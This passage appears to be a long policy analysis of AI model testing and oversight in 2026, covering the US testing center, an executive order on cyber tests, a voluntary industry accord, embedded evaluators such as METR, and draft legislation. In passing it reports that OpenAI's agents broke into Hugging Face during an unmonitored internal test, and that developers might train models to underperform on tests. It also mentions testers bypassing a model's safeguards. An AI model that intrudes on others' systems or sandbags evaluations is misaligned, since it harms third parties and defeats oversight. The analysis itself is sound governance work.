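Private organizations have done much of the best public work on these risks. Active Site ran its trial without a government in charge. SecureBio built or helped build several of the tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, and SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio compared the model with PhD-level experts and had it carry out complex tasks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

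Government expertise is also less useful if nobody can bring it together. In the United States, the nuclear specialists work for the Energy Department, while health, agriculture, defense and intelligence agencies each have some expertise in biological threats. Some of this expertise has shrunk. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that the administration was reviving biosecurity work years after deep cuts to the departments concerned. A developer that needs an answer within a month, before a launch, may find it much easier to use SecureBio.

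Developers still decide how much private testing to allow. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, considers companies' testing useful but says it follows no common standard and is vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also points out that no comprehensive federal system requires outside audits or review before release. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need to agree before a crisis on clear triggers for action.

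The nuclear filter suggests that a government could sensibly concentrate on secrets and knowledge of real attackers, and leave most ordinary biology questions to companies and private groups. As with aircraft, the government would still need enough of its own experts to judge their work.

### The price of secrecy

Outside scientists can't check many of the tests described here in the usual way, by reading the methods and repeating the experiment. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, since a good test of weapons knowledge could itself help an attacker. But this means an outside virologist can't tell whether the questions measure the skills an attacker would need.

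The institute also uses AI models to grade many of the answers and says that checking how well these graders work remains a major part of its work. Outsiders could help with this if they could see more of the questions and answers. Their help would be especially valuable because nobody can check these tests against real disasters the way researchers checked crash ratings against road deaths.

Companies also keep secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, promises in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* to publish its nuclear material only after careful review by experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines what three unusually detailed reports from developers included or omitted about their chemical and biological tests. Publishing more about how a test works, without the dangerous answers, would let other scientists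 find some of its faults.

Active Site's trial shows that some biological questions can be studied openly. Active Site registered its main measure of success before the trial began, did not tell the people assessing the samples which group had produced them, and published its methods. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the board. The industry may have welcomed the modest result, but the trial's precautions made it difficult for anyone to influence the scoring.

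Using a harmless virus made this openness much easier, but no comparable public experiment is possible for the most sensitive nuclear questions. For those, a government could let a few independent scientists with security clearances examine its secret tests and say publicly whether the methods were sound. Everyone else would still have to trust those scientists, but that is better than trusting the agency alone.

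### The science advisers' report

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force asked outside experts on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council brings together leading figures in science and technology to advise the president, according to *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (The White House, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and the control and accountability of models.

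The task force has 120 days for its work. If that period began when the group adopted its charter on October 15, it would end around mid-February 2027. No finished report from the council had appeared by early December. The council is an advisory body, so it will probably have to rely on tests that developers, private groups and government agencies have already run. If it uses secret results, it will also have to decide how much of its reasoning to show other scientists.

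## The US testing center: wide access, little money and doubts about independence

By May 2026, five major American developers had agreed to let the US center test their models before release. Six months later, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing model evaluations, and its staff were informally reporting to the White House. The center found access to models easier to get than the money and independence it needed to use that access well.

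### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the center on November 1, 2023 and placed it in NIST, which already tested facial recognition programs for buyers. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes how NIST has compared these programs since 2017. Developers submit them voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. An airport can use the ranking to choose a supplier. Brookings wanted the center to do the same for general-purpose models. It accepted much of the adoption argument, saying that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away, but still thought public testers were necessary.

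OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the center access to their major new models before and after release. That November, the center published an evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reporting that it had bypassed the model's safeguards with publicly known techniques. Its report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on December 18, 13 days after the company released the full model. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but the full model's first users did not have them.

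In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, listed voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators among CAISI's tasks.

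Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order from President Trump that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After this order, the center was renamed a second time, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Dropping the word "safety" from the center's name mattered less than it might seem. After its first name change, the center found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Brookings had called "safety" a misnomer, because policymakers also want AI that is reliable, secure and fair.

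### What developers agreed to in May 2026

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in having testing agreements with the center. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center may test these companies' models before and after public release and do related research. As in its earlier tests, developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement.

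The center brings together experts from other parts of the government in a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. These experts can take part in testing, including in classified facilities. Bringing them together may be one of the center's most useful functions, because a developer can deal with one office instead of finding the right person in each department.

No law requires developers to sign an agreement with the center, and the center can't order a company to fix a model or delay its release. NIST describes the product improvements that follow its tests as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The new agreements cover some of those developers.

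Quartz (2026) reports that the center removed details of the three agreements from its website later in May without explaining why.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that created a second testing process, for hacking ability alone. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

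The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, decides whether a model is covered. The director must first consult other officials, including the White House's national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for designing the process. The Commerce Department, which runs the US center, has only a consulting role.

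A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as power grid operators and banks. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. If Anthropic had first shared Claude Mythos Preview with outside partners on April 7, the day it announced the model, the government could have had it under the order from about March 8. Officials would have had a month to study the model before dozens of other organizations received it.

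The order also says that the relevant section does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can ignore the process, or take part and then release a model despite the NSA's concerns.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be covered. The center's own agreements cover more than cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order provided no new money and left unclear who would do some of the technical work.

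An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft because he worried it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Media reports credited the investor David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, with helping to persuade him.

The government soon stopped a model without using the new process. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off Fable 5, days after its launch. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter said officials feared users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He knew of no earlier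 case in which the government had told a leading AI company to shut off a model.

The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company. That is a good argument for government testing capacity. Without skilled testers, a government can't check such a tip itself and has to trust either the accuser or the accused, and both companies have money at stake.

### A testing framework that stayed secret

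The administration finalized the details of its voluntary cyber tests by August 3. The White House official who announced this did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Anthropic's staff were invited to discuss the tests at the White House the next day.

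More than a month later the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News (2026) reported. By then a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had sued several agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

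Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid being covered. Attackers might also learn which weaknesses worry the NSA most. But these reasons don't apply to the basic rules, such as who sees the results and what happens if a developer disputes them.

### Why the center stopped publishing evaluations

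On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Trump's order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The center could still test models and share its results inside the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

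Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Their complaint was reasonable, because the center had been testing models' hacking ability since 2024 and had the developers' cooperation. Involving the NSA made sense because it knows much more about real attacks and has its own secure facilities, but its involvement did not require the center to stop publishing.

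The center has continued to publish advice on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI models help people with tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It has also published practices for preparing for and handling incidents during AI training and testing, a useful subject after the summer's break-ins. But in early December the latest evaluation of a named model in NIST's news list was still the center's April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1.

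The pause has therefore lasted well beyond August, when officials finished the cyber framework. If they needed the pause only to put the order into effect, they could have ended it then, at least for cyber tests.

Secret tests can still do some good. When the center finds a flaw in a product, it can tell the developer, which may then fix it. This fills gaps in the developer's knowledge, but it doesn't help buyers tell a safe model from an unsafe one, just as crash tests wouldn't help car buyers if NHTSA sent the results only to manufacturers.

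Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish again where possible. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he said public findings help researchers across the industry and the center's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also supported a role for the NSA and wanted the two agencies to work together. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August about gaps in the center's assessment of Chinese models, according to a headline carried by Targeted News Service.

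The case for secrecy is weakest for DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download the weights, so attackers can run the same tests as the center. A report on an unreleased American model's abilities might reveal trade secrets or show foreign spies that the model is worth stealing. But the center could still publish once the model launches and leave out the dangerous details, as the UK institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

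### A $10 million budget and an acting director

The center has a budget of $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, notes that this is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The center has done good work on this budget, but the money limits how many models its engineers can examine and how thoroughly. It completed about 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements. At $10 million a year, it could have spent less than $450,000 on each, even with no other expenses. The UK institute took five months to build a single cyber range, and a large laboratory trial of biological uplift takes months to run.

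The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger center would need 80 to 150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, and another $155 million to $275 million for setup. The upper figures include much that the current center does not do, such as emergency warnings to the president and basic research on how to control AI. But even the lowest annual figure is nearly seven times the present budget.

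The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20 after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, took over as acting director.

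In November Raman still had both jobs. Fall may well have planned to leave, but the center's main asset is the trust of a few large companies, and it needs someone who stays long enough to earn that trust. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to defend his testers when other agencies want to take over their work.

The agencies that Trump's order put in charge are short of staff or expertise, according to the Brennan Center. It reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million. It also argues that the Treasury Department knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's whole response to AI.

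### Reporting to the White House

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about it, ABC News reports.

Critics fear that this will bring politics into the center's work. White House officials might ask for changes to a finding that embarrassed a friendly company, or bury it. They might also exaggerate the danger of a model made by a company they dislike. The government's feud with Anthropic gives this worry some basis. In February the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional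 abuse of power. The Brennan Center says the Fable 5 suspension raised questions about whether the feud had influenced the decision, although allies of the administration denied that.

Others think being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible, because the June order had given its rivals the leading roles, and a small office inside NIST can easily lose an argument with the Treasury or the NSA. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it.

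Direct access to the president can be reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists wants the head of its proposed center to advise the president and the National Security Council, and to put urgent warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing, with a law defining that role. An informal arrangement leaves it unclear who may ask for changes to a report, and makes it harder for Congress to find out whether anyone did.

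Both readings could be right, since an office can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to contradict it in public. Cairncross's part in stopping the reports supports the critics. A public report written under the new arrangement that embarrassed an important American company would be good evidence for the other side.

### Why OpenAI wants a stronger center

In early June, OpenAI called for a stronger center and asked policymakers to give it more money. News that officials had stopped the center's reports came the following week. OpenAI has several commercial reasons to want good public testers, even though the center tests its products.

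The center's engineers find flaws that could harm OpenAI's customers, and taxpayers cover much of the cost. Cautious buyers also trust the engineers' approval more than OpenAI's own assurances. If all the leading developers go through the same tests, a careful company has less reason to fear that a rival will gain an advantage by skipping them.

A developer may also prefer dealing with a technical office to receiving sudden directives from other officials. Anthropic lost the use of a new product almost overnight because of a directive from another part of the Commerce Department. If the government has testers it trusts, a developer at least has a chance to show that a tip is wrong before officials act on it. A strong federal center might also weaken the case for separate state rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has worked on a draft that would make the center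 permanent and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Skeptics could reply that OpenAI willingly supports a tester that has no power to stop it. That may be partly true, but it doesn't make the request a bad one. OpenAI's position also counts against the strongest version of the adoption argument, because a developer would gain much less from government testing if customers could already tell which models were safe.

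### Protecting the testers from politics

The obvious remedy for political interference is to establish the center by law. It currently exists because successive commerce secretaries have chosen to keep it, and they have been free to rename it and change its mission. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would make the center permanent and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

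A law would make the center much harder to abolish or ignore, but it would not guarantee honest reports, because a White House can still hold back the findings of an agency that Congress created. The law would need to specify which results the center must publish and how soon. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes annual reports to Congress, a review by Congress's auditors after three years and a study of the center's scientific rigor by the National Academies. Such reviews would not prevent interference, but they would make it riskier.

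Another problem with Trump's order is that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process could tell if the standard were wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Outside organizations run these centers for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on AI developers for money. They also already have secure buildings and relevant experts. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

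This proposal would make testers more independent of industry than of the government, since these centers depend on federal agencies for their funding. But a laboratory with its own scientists and reputation might find errors that NSA staff had missed, and an official who overruled it would have to ignore a written assessment.

The same proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and secret criteria make it easy for officials to favor their friends. Publishing the criteria matters more now because of a program called Gold Eagle. According to Quartz, it would let the government decide which partners may use the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which goes further than the voluntary system in Trump's order. If the criteria were public, a rural hospital that officials turned down could at least check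 whether it had qualified.

### Delay, capture, leaks and pay

The June order limits delay by giving the government at most 30 days. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if officials had not finished by then or still disagreed with the developer about a fix. The developer could apparently go ahead, but it might reasonably fear retaliation.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. The UK institute needed only four days to run GPT-6.2 Astra through a cyber range it had already built. Active Site's trial of beginners in a laboratory ran from June to August, so a similar trial could not fit into a 30-day review. Testers can save time by building their tests in advance and examining early versions of a model during training. They could then spend the last few weeks checking what had changed. They would have to publish the results of slower trials later and use them to judge the next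 model.

A center that acts as industry's contact point and depends on voluntary access is vulnerable to capture by industry, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. The testers know that if a harsh report led a developer to stop sharing its models, they would have little to do. Companies can also appeal to officials above the testers. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

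A legal right of access would remove the threat that developers could shut the center out, and some of the bills before Congress would require tests of certain models. Private evaluators also depend on developers, who usually choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a neutral body that would accredit evaluators, fund them and help assign them to audits, so that they would have less reason to please the companies they examine. The government could also compare several evaluators' results with its own, which would make it easier to notice if one had become too friendly with developers.

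The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to government testing now that AI models are more capable. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A thief who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it without anyone knowing. Trump's order requires the framework to protect confidential information and guard against dishonest insiders, but these requirements alone won't stop a foreign intelligence service.

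Testers can avoid much of this risk by using a model on the developer's computers. But some tests require the weights, and others use nuclear secrets that the government will not send to a company. For these, a Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by other countries. The memo cites an estimate that it would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. The difficult part is the security, which existing data centers don't provide. The memo says that if nobody can build such a facility in time, the government should not hold the weights at all, even though this would severely limit its tests.

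The government can't match the pay at leading AI companies, but it can improve its usual offer. The same memo suggests faster hiring, higher pay scales for senior scientists and bonuses for those who stay. Some people will accept less money to work on classified problems or serve the public, but they will still want colleagues, computers and some confidence that their office will exist in three years. If each expert cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for equipment.

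Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice the current budget but less than a third of the memo's lowest estimate. He called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding and promised to work on the amount.

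Even a generous authorization would give recruits little security, because Congress would still have to provide the money through separate appropriations, usually one year at a time. The memo therefore proposes a multi-year appropriation reserved for the center, so that testers could plan a trial or accept a job without waiting for the next budget.

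## The September 2026 accord and the bills that go further

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves AI testing to the companies and to auditors they hire. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stricter plans. Two would assign the testing to independent private organizations, and the third would assign it to government employees.

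### What the companies promised

According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the US center test its models.

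Under the accord, each company is to set up "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor", who checks whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board then examines the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text mentions that the voluntary steps might eventually become law.

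The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The accord gave no dates, but on December 3 the White House published dates that the companies had agreed to at a meeting with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

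The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now tell if a company is late. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards for the audits are due. An auditor hired that early could help write good standards, but it would then be checking its own work.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

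Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the several layers of auditing and the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. This is close to the adoption argument, but it concedes that customers' own experience isn't enough if they need auditors before they will trust AI.

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies meet their deadline, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Congress rarely passes a law that quickly, and after it does, agencies need time to write rules and hire staff. The accord may also make the most difference at companies that had done the least outside testing.

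Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the main objection in a Brookings article, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). He argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope matters because an audit can miss risks that fall outside it. In June 2026, an auditor hired to check only OpenAI's released products could honestly have given the company a good report. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that the company's monitors were not covering.

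Financial auditors have less of this problem because accounting rules determine what a company must include in its books. An AI developer under the accord can write its own rules and then pay an auditor to confirm that it follows them. The auditor may still catch honest mistakes, such as a filter that someone forgot to switch on.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers can reduce AI's risks to Americans. He points out that the public suffers the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. A board committee is not well suited to correct this, since directors mainly look after the company and its shareholders. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

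Trump's other remarks that day give the critics some support. He promised that the government would not limit AI's development and described a race with China in which there is no "second place". Officials who see AI this way may be reluctant to act on a bad audit. Amodei was more cautious about the accord he had just signed, saying the way to address the risks "is still under discussion".

Also on September 29, an objection in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. One senator can block a bill that its supporters try to pass without a recorded vote, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators opposed it.

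### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators could make self-policing more credible if developers let them see enough. In September, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

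This is a big change from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, which relied on what the company had written. Reviewers who work on site can learn about unreported problems and ask engineers why a safeguard was off on a particular day.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive information. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used this power and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew that most of the best evidence was missing. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing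 what had been removed.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw that OpenAI has yet to fix, but if the delay lasted until after a launch, the first customers would have to choose without the report.

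Having several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly opinion. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

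Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

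Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism. METR also published its harsh review of Anthropic's risk report five days after the announcement, so friendship evidently hadn't kept its reviewers quiet. The point about authority is harder to answer. A developer can withdraw a voluntary invitation whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send a government supervisor home because it dislikes her report.

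### When the company chooses its auditor

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. The accord also requires an "independent" auditor but lets the company hire the auditor. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, examined the same difficulty in OpenAI's June proposals for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls it the standard problem of auditor independence.

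Anthropic's own draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress in the fall, would allow developers to pay evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator could still worry about next year's contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the evaluator's chance of being rehired from 90 percent to 50 percent. The report would cost the evaluator an average of $2 million in future income, even though the developer had fixed this year's fee in advance.

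One remedy Khan mentions is rotation, which requires a company to change auditors every few years. An auditor that will soon lose the client has less to gain by pleasing it. But rotation works badly if there are very few good auditors, and each new one would need months to learn a developer's systems. The other remedy is to have someone else choose the auditor, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes with its neutral clearinghouse. The developer could still pay for the audit, perhaps through a fee to the clearinghouse.

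Neither remedy deals with redactions. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies leave trade secrets and security information out of their public reports, and Khan thinks these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests that companies also file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. METR's table shows that evidence is missing, but a regulator with the full report could decide whether the company had a good reason to remove it. The regulator would need officials who understand the evidence, so even a system of private audits needs some government testing capacity.

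Khan also questions whether Congress should create a new private industry of assessors. The federal government uses private assessors to check the cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on the developers for their income and could work more easily with classified information. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable if the number of models grows.

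Direct government testing is feasible because there are few developers, but it wouldn't be easy. Public testers would have to hire from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked at the companies they would be testing. Khan therefore wants rules to keep former employees away from decisions about their old companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

OpenAI's blueprint goes well beyond the accord in one respect, because it would eventually require the US center to evaluate the most capable models before release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded. But the center could not block a release, and if the center missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

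That deadline addresses a fair concern that a slow government could delay developers. But Khan points out that the rule would constrain developers least when the center was most overloaded. She suggests a short, limited extension instead of automatic permission. The center has a small budget, so it might need such extensions often.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Registered evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

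High thresholds stop officials from blocking a model over an embarrassing answer or a false police tip. The word "imminent" is more of a problem, because biological tests rarely show that a disaster is about to happen. Anthropic strengthened Claude Opus 4's safeguards in 2025 without proof that the model was dangerous. A government held to the draft's standard would probably have needed much better evidence to act, though a somewhat higher standard makes sense because blocking a release is more drastic than adding filters.

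Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had been working on a national AI law since at least June. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called Trump's voluntary 30-day review an important step but said many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

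In July, Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. Representative Scott Franklin, another Republican sponsor, liked that it focused on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

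Independent verification organizations would conduct the audits. These are private companies that the government would license to check developers' safety claims. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left research group in Washington, explains the system. Under the July bill, an organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if it was still in development.

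Sexton sees advantages in this arrangement because private auditors may work faster than an agency and keep the tests somewhat separate from the White House. He compares a government testing agency to the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to reach a decision. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. He also worries that a president could use control over releases to punish a company. The government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June and later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

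But the Commerce secretary would still make the decision under the July bill, so the bill would not remove politics from it. Developers would pay the organizations that audit them, which Sexton says could turn badly designed auditing organizations into rubber stamps. He also notes that nobody would have to decide before a launch whether to block the model. An auditor would warn of an extreme danger but would not have to certify that there was none.

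Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although she says they are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this version the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

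Requiring reports of safety incidents may be harder than it sounds. A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which attacks count. Congress could avoid some of this trouble by listing clear cases, such as an AI agent entering another organization's computers without permission.

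### The MONITOR Act

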